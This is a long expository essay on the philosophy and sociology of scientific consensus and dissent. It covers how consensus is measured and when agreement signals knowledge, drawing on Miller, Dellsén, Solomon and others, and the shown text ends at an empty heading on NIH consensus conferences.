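# Scientific Consensus and Organized Dissent: Which Better Serves the Truth?

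## What consensus and dissent mean in science

A scientific consensus is agreement on a claim by a large enough share of the relevant experts. Legislators cite it, judges use it to choose between rival expert witnesses, and scientists in neighboring fields build on it without redoing the work. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether it deserves that trust, and about what a field loses when its members try hard to agree.

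Suppose a health ministry asks twelve specialists whether a screening test saves lives, and eight say yes and four say no. The chair can keep them talking until all twelve sign one statement, or report the split with the reasons on each side. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Boaz Miller names the US National Institutes of Health and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as bodies that have issued consensus statements to answer disputed questions. Reporting the split is a simple form of organized dissent, meaning disagreement that an institution deliberately protects, funds, assigns or records.

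A signed statement can be hard to interpret. The Journalist's Resource, a reference site for reporters, notes that a consensus statement may convey agreement across a science or only the collective opinion of one panel. The twelve signatures also would not show whether the four holdouts had changed their minds or had only stopped objecting.

### How much agreement, and of what kind

Two people can have a scientific disagreement, but it sounds odd to say that they have reached a scientific consensus. In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, Finnur Dellsén takes this as a sign that consensus applies mainly to larger groups. Unanimity is stricter than consensus because it requires every relevant expert to agree. Dissent is the rejection of a consensus view by some of the relevant experts, so it can coexist with consensus but not with unanimity. If enough experts reject the view, the field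 becomes divided and there is no longer a consensus to dissent from.

Dellsén doubts that a single percentage of agreement among scientists defines a consensus, and thinks the required share depends on the context. A 51-to-49 split is only a bare majority, but requiring 100% would rule out cases that most people count as consensus, including the often-quoted 97% agreement that humans are warming the climate.

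A percentage also doesn't show who holds which view. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker requires complete agreement among the experts, but Miller replies that any large enough community will contain a few dissenters. A handful of scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and nobody concludes that the question is open. Miller would say a community has a consensus when the view is well institutionalized and the dissenters are marginal. Dellsén imagines a field in which only a slight majority, or even a minority, endorses a theory, but that group includes all the most influential researchers. It seems natural in some ways to call this a consensus too. But people can lose influence for reasons unrelated to evidence, so a consensus in this sense might reveal more about who runs the field than about its subject.

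Agreement varies in kind as well as in amount. The simplest kind is shared belief, as when everyone on a street believes that the corner shop closes at six. People can also share a degree of confidence. If five friends look at the same sky and each puts the chance of rain near 60%, they agree, even though none of them believes outright that it will rain. On Dellsén's rough definition, a group has this kind of consensus if, for some number *c* and some reasonably small margin *ε*, a high enough proportion of its members have a confidence between *c* − *ε* and *c* + *ε*. With *c* at 0.6 and *ε* at 0.05, most of the friends must have a confidence between 55% and 65%. *c* can also be 0.5, in which case the experts agree that a claim is as likely to be true as false.

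Dellsén, following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, uses "acceptance" to mean deciding to treat a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A family ordering food for a party may assume that all thirty guests will come, though none of them expects all thirty. Scientists routinely do the same when they derive predictions from a theory they privately think too speculative to be true, or when they use Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly speaking false but accurate enough for most purposes. Miller observes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that philosophers of science care less about what a scientist personally believes than about what that scientist publicly accepts for the sake of research.

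So "do the experts agree?" can have three different answers at once. The twelve specialists might all accept, for the purpose of writing guidance, that the test saves lives, while eight of them believe it and their confidence runs from 30% to 95%. (A group can also jointly accept a claim, letting it stand as the group's view whatever the members think.)

### How researchers detect a consensus

The direct way to measure scientific consensus is to ask scientists. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) sent a one-question survey to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. It asked how far they agreed that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". Of the 33.9% who replied, a high rate for such surveys, 93.2% agreed. That looks low for such a secure claim, but lack of expertise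 doesn't explain it, since physicists agreed at about the same rate (93.5%).

Wording probably explains part of it. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. Vickers and colleagues suspected that the legal-sounding phrase worked badly in Spanish, so they wrote to CONICET scientists again, asking whether they agreed that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease. Of 143 who replied, 142 agreed, a rise of more than twenty points, though the scientific answer had not changed. The phrase may not be the only cause of the difference, because the local coordinator had introduced herself as a philosopher in the first invitation, and some recipients may have taken the question as a test of philosophical subtlety.

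The result also depends on who replies. Agreement stood at 95.2% after the first 4,505 answers and fell to 93.2% by the end, which implies that only about 89% of the late repliers agreed. Nobody knows how the two thirds who did not reply would have answered. The scoring method matters too, since an analyst can keep or drop the neutral answers and can count "strongly agree" once or twice. Vickers and colleagues conclude that no single way of deriving the percentage is correct, and they prefer to use a near-certain claim as a baseline. If the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 scores 93%, a similarly worded claim about the climate should not have to score higher to count as a solid consensus.

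Surveys have another weakness, which the sociologist and philosopher Steve Fuller has raised. Respondents may choose the same answer for unrelated reasons or while understanding the question differently. Fuller regards such agreement as accidental, not as genuine consensus. Miller requires less agreement. He holds that experts who share formalisms, basic categories and standards of evidence agree enough to do research together, even if their deeper convictions differ.

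A second method avoids questionnaires and looks at what scientists publish. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) sorted 11,944 abstracts of climate papers by their position on human-caused warming. Of these, 66.4% expressed no position, and 97.1% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming, which is the source of the 97% figure. The weakness of this method is that an abstract with no position is ambiguous. Its authors may have had doubts, or they may have seen no need to restate something their readers already accepted. Cook and colleagues partly checked this by inviting authors to rate their own papers. On those ratings, the share with no position fell to 35.5%, while endorsement among the rest barely changed, at 97.2%. This is some evidence against hidden doubt, although it comes only from the authors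 who took part. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) later examined 3,000 papers drawn at random from 88,125 and found a consensus above 99%.

Coding thousands of abstracts is slow and depends on the coders' judgment. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) tried to avoid relying on that judgment by using only citations. Their algorithm finds clusters in the network of papers that cite one another. They reasoned that rival camps mostly cite their own members, so a contested literature falls into separate clusters, and the divisions fade as the dispute settles. They found that researchers studying smoking in the 1950s kept returning to old questions, while climate researchers quickly turned recent answers into new questions.

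The method assumes that citations signal agreement more often than disagreement. Jeroen Bruggeman and two colleagues objected that separating approving citations from critical ones produces different clusters. Shwed and Bearman defended their procedure in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, but the objection is awkward for them because someone would have to read the papers to separate the citations, which the method was meant to avoid.

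Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do some of the reading. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on high-temperature superconductivity. Physicists have argued for decades about why certain materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory cannot explain. The team took the most-cited tenth of some 180,000 papers on superconductivity and had a model score each one from 0 to 5 for its support of each of nine proposed mechanisms. Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism, and those supported 1.79 on average. The scores show a divided field in which support shifted each time someone discovered a new family of materials. This profile is arguably more informative than a single percentage, but selecting papers by citations favors views that already had an audience. In a check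 of only 50 papers, the scores stayed fairly stable when the team reworded the instructions and varied most when it switched models. Even stable scores can be inaccurate, and this field has no agreed answer to check them against.

### How agreement breaks down and returns

All these methods measure agreement without explaining where it comes from. The best-known explanation is Thomas Kuhn's. In Dellsén's summary, Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, saw the history of science as long stretches of agreement separated by short periods of upheaval.

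During the long stretches between upheavals, the researchers in a field share a paradigm, a package of central theories, definitions, methods and model solutions that they take for granted. Physicists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries shared Newton's laws, his notion of mass, and his explanation of the planets' orbits as a model of how to solve problems. A shared paradigm produces agreement on the big questions because a physicist who rejected Newton's laws, with no rival framework available, would have been giving up on physics. It produces agreement on smaller questions because everyone judges new theories by the same standards. Upheavals start with anomalies, which are problems that the paradigm should solve but doesn't. Some researchers lose faith in the paradigm and look for a replacement. If they find one, the field has two paradigms for a while, and its researchers disagree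 about which to accept. On Kuhn's account, Einstein's physics displaced Newton's partly because some physicists converted to it and partly because younger physicists chose to work on it.

The philosopher Larry Laudan, who was broadly sympathetic, objected in 1984 that Kuhn's account explains how agreement breaks down but not how it returns. Kuhn also held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that their supporters share no standards for settling the dispute. Without shared standards, supporters of the losing paradigm would have no basis for judging the other one better, and so no clear reason to switch. Recruitment of the young can't fully explain the return of agreement either, because a field that had to wait for its older members to retire would take decades to settle, and agreement often returns quickly.

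Dellsén sketches a repair that draws on later work about trust. Scientists rarely check the evidence for each theory themselves and instead rely on colleagues who have. If the few who examined the evidence reach the same verdict, it can spread through a field fast, which answers Laudan's point about speed. The account also predicts that disagreement will last where researchers don't communicate, where they don't trust one another, or where the few who looked closely are split. But if most of a field is relying on the verdict of a few, a head count overstates how many people have judged the evidence for themselves.

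### A proposal to drop the word

In a 2025 editorial in *Science*, the journal's editor Holden Thorp argued that the public mistakes "consensus" for something like an opinion poll result. John Hawks writes in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that Thorp wants policymakers to say "convergence of evidence" instead, because scientists use the word "consensus" to mean that independent lines of inquiry have led to the same conclusion. Thorp cites the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who observes that opponents can discredit an appeal to consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree.

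Dissenting scientists are easy to find even when most scientists agree. Vickers and colleagues point out that if 20,000 scientists answer a survey and 93% agree, about 1,400 do not, so a petition with a thousand names is no surprise. The Discovery Institute, which campaigns against evolutionary theory, has collected more than a thousand signatures from "scientists" in a sense broad enough to include surgeons and civil engineers. At least ten million people in the world are scientists in that sense, so a thousand dissenters among them is compatible with 99.99% agreement.

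It is less clear whether a new phrase would help. Hawks doubts it, because researchers in one field tend to have the same advisers, funders and reviewers, which may be why their evidence converges. He prefers the nineteenth-century term "consilience", for agreement among different kinds of evidence from different disciplines. Research on public messages gives Thorp mixed support. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a study of messages about medicinal cannabis, supports his view that people do not broadly understand what a scientific consensus is. But it also adds to evidence that telling people experts agree persuades them better than telling them substantial evidence exists, which counts against the new phrase. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, found that consensus messages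 corrected misperceptions of how far scientists agree and slightly shifted beliefs about the climate, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

Consensus means that scientists agree, which is different from the evidence converging on one conclusion. A layperson can learn from a decent survey whether scientists agree but, as Dellsén argues, is rarely in a position to judge whether the evidence converges.

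There are four main views on what the chair of a split panel should do. The historian Naomi Oreskes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defend agreement among experts, under suitable conditions, as a layperson's best guide to the truth. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that consensus often grows out of an accidental accumulation of interests and influences, and should not be the goal of inquiry. Advocates of a division of cognitive labor want researchers spread across rival hypotheses, so that a field does not abandon a good idea before anyone has tested it properly. John Beatty and Alfred Moore would have the panel agree that its deliberation was adequate, let one view stand as the group's, and keep the remaining dissent public.

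## Agreement among experts as evidence of truth

The case for deferring to scientific consensus starts from the fact that most people lack the data and training to judge for themselves questions such as whether carbon dioxide is warming the planet. According to Miller, Anderson concedes that biases and interests affect scientific controversies but argues that science is still the most reliable route to the truth, so laypeople have no better option than to trust a scientific consensus. Someone who rejects it has to rely on something else, perhaps a little reading or one dissenting professor, which will usually be less reliable.

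In *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes explains why experts deserve trust. She denies that there is a single scientific method and thinks claims become trustworthy because scientists vet them rigorously. She also draws lessons from cases where the vetting failed. In a passage reprinted in Science Friday's *Why Should We Trust Science?*, she gives peer review as an example of this vetting and claims only that such practices raise the odds of a reliable result. Elsewhere she lists five marks of a good theory: inductive support, successful predictions, survival of attempts to refute it, convergence of different kinds of evidence, and explanatory success. Miller points out that if these marks justify trust, the consensus itself adds no justification. A minority theory with all five would then deserve more belief than a majority theory with none.

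Peter Vickers, first author of the COVID-19 survey described earlier, offers the boldest defense. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. One eminent physicist's opinion does not meet it, so the standard is not undermined by Lord Kelvin, whom sceptics like to quote because he reportedly said around 1900 that physics had nothing new to discover.

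In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai sets out the support for this. Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the standard long ago and still stand. He also holds that whenever scientists later rejected a widely accepted claim, at least 6% or so of the specialists had still been debating it. He reasons that scientists are rewarded for finding faults, so if there were still room for doubt, well over 5% of them would have raised it. But Vickers grants that scientists also feel pressure to conform, perhaps more now than in Kuhn's day, and he ultimately rests his case on the historical record alone. That record is less certain than the percentages suggest, because no one polled earlier scientists, such as the physicists of 1850, on their views.

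Alai objects that if conformity could produce a 95% consensus, past successes would be a weak guide to future ones. He tries to supply the missing explanation with risky predictions. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, correctly to within one degree. A random guess would have had about a 1 in 180 chance of landing that close, and Alai infers that the hypotheses they relied on had only a 1 in 180 chance of being false. This doesn't follow, because the chance that a false theory makes a correct prediction differs from the chance that a theory with a correct prediction is false, which also depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand. Still, a striking successful prediction could plausibly convince a whole field quickly and for good reasons.

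The 95% threshold is also hard to apply. In the survey by Vickers and colleagues, even agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of it, although they surveyed scientists in general and Vickers's threshold applies to the relevant specialists.

### How much each extra expert adds

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust a majority over an individual. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member is right with the same probability above one half, and their votes are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

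With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

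Miller notes that it is unclear in which real cases the two conditions hold, or how anyone could tell. Experts are usually better than a coin toss, but perhaps not on a question where the available evidence is misleading. Dellsén is more hopeful, pointing to versions of the theorem with weaker conditions and to some empirical reasons to think those conditions often hold.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because experts train in the same departments and read the same papers. The resulting loss of accuracy is easiest to calculate when experts estimate a quantity and someone averages their answers. If *n* experts make errors that are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100/10.9, or about 9 independent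 experts.

Adding more experts barely helps, because the effective number approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million experts count as fewer than ten independent ones. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from person to person but not the ones they share. The formula doesn't apply directly to majority votes, where the result also depends on how errors cluster in groups larger than pairs, but a head count still overstates the evidence if the voters tend to make the same mistakes.

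Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* discusses an extreme case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. On Goldman's account, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who hears a claim from a colleague and thinks critically about it before agreeing can partly meet this condition.

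Miller thinks Goldman requires experts to be too independent of one another. Large groups whose members divide up the work and rely on one another's results often do better than isolated individuals, and discussion can improve a conclusion even though it makes the participants' views less independent.

### What happens when people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people's judgments depend on one another's in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime statistics, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw nothing. The students who saw other answers gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their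 group's collective error did not shrink. The true value also tended to end up near the edge of the narrowed range, so an outsider who expected it in the middle would have been wrong.

In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), Simon Farrell reanalyzed the same data and found that individual answers had become more accurate. The two findings are compatible because a person who moves toward the group's average usually moves closer to the truth, even if the average does not change.

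Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that seeing other people's estimates can make a group's average more accurate. They put 1,360 online participants into groups and varied who could see whose estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the average improved as people revised their answers. The people who started out closest to the truth revised least, so they pulled the others toward them. When everyone could see one central person's estimates, the group drifted toward that person's estimate, and its average was more likely to get worse.

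In a later reanalysis, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues combined four experimental datasets with 2,885 participants. They found that whether a dominant person helps or harms the group depends on both the shape of the network and how the initial, independent estimates are distributed.

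All of these participants were guessing at numbers, with no evidence to examine together and no careers at stake, so the size of the effects probably doesn't transfer to science, though the mechanism might. Convergence helped where the better-informed people kept to their estimates and nobody had outsized influence. An outsider who sees only the final agreement can't tell whether that happened.

### Tests for a knowledge-based consensus

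Philosophers have therefore looked for signs that a consensus is knowledge-based, meaning that the experts' knowledge explains it better than bias, pressure or luck does.

Tucker proposes three conditions. The experts must be free from coercion, unlike Soviet biologists, who risked the Gulag for rejecting Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation. They must be "uniquely heterogeneous", sharing no interest, ideology or power relationship that could account for their agreement. And there must be enough of them to make coincidence unlikely. Tucker compares the second condition to a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group have only the drug in common, it probably explains their recovery, just as knowledge probably explains agreement in a diverse group that has nothing else in common. He applies the idea to historians in *Our Knowledge of the Past*. Vridar's *How to recognize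 a trustworthy consensus* (2025) draws a rule of thumb for outsiders from that book. The rule adds that dissenters should come from a group so uniform that its biases are easy to see.

The main objection is that different biases can lead experts to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller attributes the persistence of this mistake to several separate causes rather than one shared bias. An influential 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall made the case for the bacterial theory by infecting himself with the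 bacterium and curing himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

Tucker replies that such a coincidence of biases is very improbable, and that agreement that some experts reject, as in Miller's and Solomon's historical cases, is not a true consensus anyway. Miller answers that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something, all 100 will believe it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will believe it about 97% of the time. Real consensuses are almost never unanimous, so the rarity of accidental unanimity does not rule out that they arose by accident.

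Miller's account has three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. One of them, social calibration, requires experts to use their key terms in the same way and share standards of evidence. The consensus document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo arguably failed this condition, because phrases such as "reproductive rights" and "family planning" stayed open to several readings. Physicists who dispute the interpretation of quantum mechanics meet it, since they all use the same mathematics, but their consensus covers only the theory's empirical content. Dellsén worries that, in practice, a layperson would have to become an amateur sociologist of science to check this condition.

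Apparent consilience requires varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree. If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, it is probably not an artifact of one instrument. Miller requires only apparent agreement because scientists have no agreed way of combining mixed evidence, and different methods can give different answers from the same studies. The obvious weakness of this requirement is that an interested party could make the evidence seem to agree.

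His third condition, social diversity, is meant to address that weakness. Suppose population studies, chemical analyses and other research all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but you then learn that tobacco companies supported every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Miller therefore wants a consensus to include people from the public and private sectors, smokers and non-smokers, men and women. He compares this to randomizing a clinical trial, which guards against unknown influences as well as known ones.

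One objection is that science produced good theories while it largely excluded women and many ethnic groups. Miller replies that some of those consensuses may have been less secure than they seemed. He cites the argument that biologists overlooked the egg's active role in fertilization because they pictured it as a Sleeping Beauty waiting for a prince. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can take the place of social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to constrain people's interpretations. The tobacco example supports Miller on independence of funding, but it is weaker support for diversity in every respect, because the problem in that case came entirely from the financial tie.

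The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a community's agreement counts as knowledge if the community has public venues for criticism, responds to criticism, publicly recognizes standards for judging theories, and gives people a say only according to their ability and relevant expertise. Goldman objects that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals satisfy a loose reading of these norms, while evolutionary biologists who ignore creationists violate a strict one. Solomon and Alan Richardson add that scientists have gained knowledge without following the norms, and that communities with critical norms may still fail to criticize. They conclude that an account of knowledge must set conditions on the resulting theory as well as on the procedure.

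### Disagreement on nearby questions

In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén looks for a sign that expert agreement can be trusted, one that an outsider can check without studying the evidence or the sociology of the field. Dellsén argues that disputes among climate scientists over a possible "pause" in global warming are a reason to trust what they do agree on, though some climate sceptics treat these disputes as a reason to distrust the scientists altogether. Agreement means more among people who often disagree, just as a friend's praise for a restaurant means more if that friend dislikes most restaurants.

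He says that disagreement on neighboring questions strengthens the case for a consensus theory if and only if experts are more likely to disagree on those questions when the theory they agree on is justified than when it is not. He finds this difference plausible because a field that has agreed on an unjustified theory probably reaches agreement too easily, and so would tend to agree on the other questions too.

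The argument also works as a comparison of two explanations. The experts may agree because each of them examined the evidence critically, or because they followed their peers or some authority. Their agreement alone fits both explanations equally well. But if they were following others, they should have done so on the neighboring questions too. Explaining why they followed only on this question requires an extra assumption, which makes that explanation less simple.

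A critic could reply that disagreement suggests experts are irrational, since rational people with the same evidence should agree. Dellsén answers that experts often have different evidence or background beliefs. Even if some are irrational, others presumably are not, and the rational ones joined the consensus too. He also limits the argument to questions within the same field, so physicists' disputes about the existence of God are no reason to trust physics.

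A harder problem comes from Kuhn's picture of science, in which researchers take a central theory for granted but may still disagree about details. In such a field, these disagreements would be weak evidence that anyone had critically examined the central theory. If Kuhn is right, the "special reason" that Dellsén counts as an extra assumption is an ordinary feature of science.

### When some dissent is better evidence than none

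Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, goes further and argues that dissent from the consensus theory can make the theory more credible. He asks the layperson to consider the possibility of groupthink, in which a majority forms and nearly all the remaining experts then adopt its view regardless of the evidence. In the early twentieth century the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and several of his colleagues then reported observing it, though it did not exist.

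Unanimity among experts is a little suspicious, because groupthink tends to produce it, while fallible experts who think for themselves will usually include a few dissenters. But unanimity also means that more experts accept the theory, which counts in its favor, so which effect is stronger depends on the probabilities involved. Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts, in which a layperson already knows that a majority accept a theory and thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each remaining expert has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The theory then gets its strongest support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

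In a smaller, invented case, twenty engineers vote on whether a bridge design is safe. Before the vote, the design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the engineers are equally likely to judge independently or to all copy one outside consultant. An independent engineer accepts a safe design 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. The consultant is right 60% of the time.

Suppose all twenty accept the design. If the design is safe, independent engineers would do this with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If it isn't, they would almost never do it. Copiers would do it with probability 0.6 if the design is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. Averaging over the two ways of judging gives 0.36 for a safe design and 0.20 for an unsafe one, so the probability that the design is safe is 0.36/0.56, or about 64%. The probability that the engineers were copying rises from 50% to 89%.

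Now suppose 18 accept and two refuse. Engineers who copy never split, so these must have judged independently. Independent engineers split this way with probability 0.29 if the design is safe and about 0.00000004 if it is unsafe. That makes the odds of safety roughly eight million to one.

No real panel could justify odds like that. They come from assuming that copiers never depart from the view they copy and that independent engineers never make the same mistake for the same reason. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in turn.

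| Assumptions | Probability of safety if 20 of 20 accept | If 18 of 20 accept |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 64% | nearly 100% |
| The prior chance of copying is 1%, not 50% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| If the design is unsafe, there is a 5% chance that the test data make it look safe to every independent engineer | 64% | 95% |
| Each copier has a 5% chance of departing from the consultant's view | 70% | 84% |
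| As in the row above, but independent engineers accept a safe design 99.9% of the time | 89% | 60% |

The result reverses in the last row, where the engineers are nearly infallible. Engineers that reliable would almost never split over a safe design if they judged it independently, so two refusals suggest a panel whose members mostly copied one another, with a couple breaking from the rest. Dellsén accepts this limit and excludes questions on which experts could hardly be wrong by now, such as whether the Earth is roughly round.

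He also proves a general rule that compares two ratios. Each is the probability that experts reach a consensus with some dissent, divided by the probability that they are unanimous. The first ratio is for experts who judge a true theory independently, and the second is for experts subject to groupthink. Dissent makes the consensus better evidence when the first ratio is larger. In the fourth row the ratios are about 2.3 and 0.5, and in the fifth the first ratio drops to about 0.0002.

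The proof assumes that without groupthink, experts have no chance of reaching either kind of agreement on a false theory. Dellsén regards this as a reasonable approximation, but the ulcer case casts doubt on it. Deference to Palmer contributed to agreement on the acid theory, but so did a plausible physiological argument and commercial interests. The theory had dissenters throughout, and their existence was not evidence that it was true.

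Conformity can also be sensible for each scientist but bad for the people who rely on scientists. A researcher who finds that most equally competent colleagues disagree has some reason to defer to them. If every dissenter does so, the field becomes unanimous, but its agreement is weaker evidence for outsiders. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should therefore judge the evidence for themselves.

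His argument for dissent depends on why people dissent. If two engineers refuse to sign because they doubt the design, their refusal is evidence that the panel was thinking independently. If the chair had assigned two engineers to object, they would have objected whether the other eighteen were thinking or copying, so an outsider could learn nothing from the number of objections.

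## Consensus as a product of social forces

Dellsén treats agreement for reasons other than the evidence as a danger that a field may or may not have avoided. Miriam Solomon thinks such reasons influence almost all of science, including its successes. In *Consensus in Science*, Solomon (2001) argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so consensus has no special connection with rationality or truth. She treats it as a special case of dissent, where the amount of dissent approaches zero, and judges both united and divided fields by whether each theory has been treated fairly.

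### Decision vectors

In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, Solomon uses the term "decision vector" for an influence that pushes a scientist toward one theory or another. She wanted a neutral term because "bias" implies a fault.

*Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray, 2008) sets out Miriam Solomon's full theory, which she calls social empiricism. Empirical decision vectors are influences that make scientists prefer theories with empirical success, such as correct predictions, explanations of known phenomena or control over natural processes. Non-empirical decision vectors include deference to authority, peer pressure, competitiveness and a taste for simple or elegant theories. Their effects depend on circumstances. For example, the desire for fame might make one scientist more careful and tempt another into fraud.

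Solomon holds that in a divided field, empirical vectors should favor each theory in proportion to its successes, while non-empirical vectors should equally favor every theory that has any success. Suppose theory A accounts for six of nine known results and theory B for the other three. A's results should then attract about twice as many researchers as B's, and prestige and habit should favor neither. A consensus on A is justified only if A accounts for all nine. If it accounts for eight and B for the ninth, someone should still work on B, even if every expert thinks A is closer to the truth.

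This rule requires individual scientists only to work on a theory with some empirical success, not to weigh the evidence impartially. Solomon gives the job of correcting imbalances mainly to administrators, who can offer grants and prizes for neglected approaches or organize conferences where people might change their minds.

### How geologists came to accept continental drift

Solomon's main example of a good consensus is plate tectonics. Early in the twentieth century Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. The rocks of South America matched those of South Africa, and fossils across the Southern Hemisphere also fitted his theory. But Wegener could not explain what moved the continents, and it seemed physically impossible for them to push through the ocean floor. Solomon finds that geologists tended to take sides rather than suspend judgment, as an impartial geologist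 might have, and that the side often depended on their background. Those who had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere tended to accept drift. Many opponents belonged to a tradition that explained the Earth by gradual change, or were impressed by the mathematics and reputation of Harold Jeffreys, who argued against drift.

One supporter, Arthur Holmes, had worked in the south and had heard a lecture on convection currents inside the Earth. His research on radioactivity gave him another reason to favor continental drift, which offered a way for heat to escape from the interior. In 1944, before the evidence was conclusive, he published a textbook arguing that convection currents moved the continents. It became the standard English-language text outside the United States. Many of the young British scientists who later developed plate tectonics had learned from it, so they started with a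 bias toward drift.

New evidence emerged by the 1960s, first from magnetized volcanic rocks and then from magnetic patterns along deep-sea ridges. Specialists in ancient magnetism tended to convert first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study layers of rock) and finally geologists who worked on the continents. Some converted because the data were their own, others because they had seen a striking presentation at a conference or felt pressure from colleagues. Several researchers whose own results had seemed to count against drift held out. Eventually plate tectonics had successes in every specialty, so even geologists who gave too much weight to their own kind of data accepted it. Solomon concludes that the community selected the theory because of its universal success, although no individual chose it for that reason.

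The order of conversion fits her account, but seismologists may also have waited for the seismic data out of good judgment rather than pride, since they understood it better than rock magnetism.

Genetics is her example of a bad consensus. In the 1920s most American and British geneticists came to believe that chromosomes controlled the cell. Embryologists saw a difficulty, because every cell in an embryo has the same chromosomes, yet the cells develop into very different tissues. Some French biologists, partly to compete with the Americans, kept studying the rest of the cell, and Boris Ephrussi's work in that tradition proved vital for understanding how cells regulate genes. But institutions, industry and the eugenics movement favored the focus on chromosomes. By the 1950s biologists had nearly reached a consensus that DNA was the cell's "master molecule", and they took many years to absorb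 Barbara McClintock's work on interactions between genes.

Around 1930, social pressures also helped physicists agree on the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which treats chance as a basic feature of nature. Solomon thinks physicists were lucky, because the rival causal interpretations they neglected had no empirical successes of their own.

### Objections to Solomon's rule

Oreskes objects in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) that the standard is too high, since arguably no theory has ever met it, not even plate tectonics. If she is right, the standard cannot separate the good consensus in geology from the bad one in genetics. Solomon could instead make it a matter of degree, so that a consensus is worse the more it makes a field neglect the successes of rival theories. That would still count against the geneticists and only slightly against the geologists,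 but it would no longer give outsiders a clear line between good and bad consensus.

Rolin and Wray object to how little Solomon asks of individual scientists. She reasons that pride and rivalry sometimes spread research effort usefully, so a theory of good science shouldn't discourage them in individuals. Rolin and Wray reply that this doesn't follow because, as she admits, the same motives can lead a whole community astray. They think scientists have a duty to defend their choice of theory when others challenge it.

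They also doubt that policymakers can identify the influences they are supposed to balance. This doubt seems right, since a funding agency in 1930 would have had to list the pressures on geologists around the world and work out how to offset them. Even counting successes is hard, because it is unclear whether matching fossils on two continents are one success or forty.

According to Miller, the philosopher Alison Wylie argues that the social factors Solomon blames for spoiling deliberation would also obstruct a fair distribution of decision vectors. The researchers who dominate a field's debates often also sit on its grant committees. Longino objects that anyone appraising a consensus should be able to say whom to trust, and that Solomon cannot because she does not analyze how decision vectors affect inquiry.

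These objections weaken the rule more than they weaken the histories behind it. Scientists can agree on a theory while a rival still explains something that the accepted theory doesn't. An outsider who hears of a consensus can at least ask whether the losing theory had successes that the winner has not matched.

### The NIH consensus conferences

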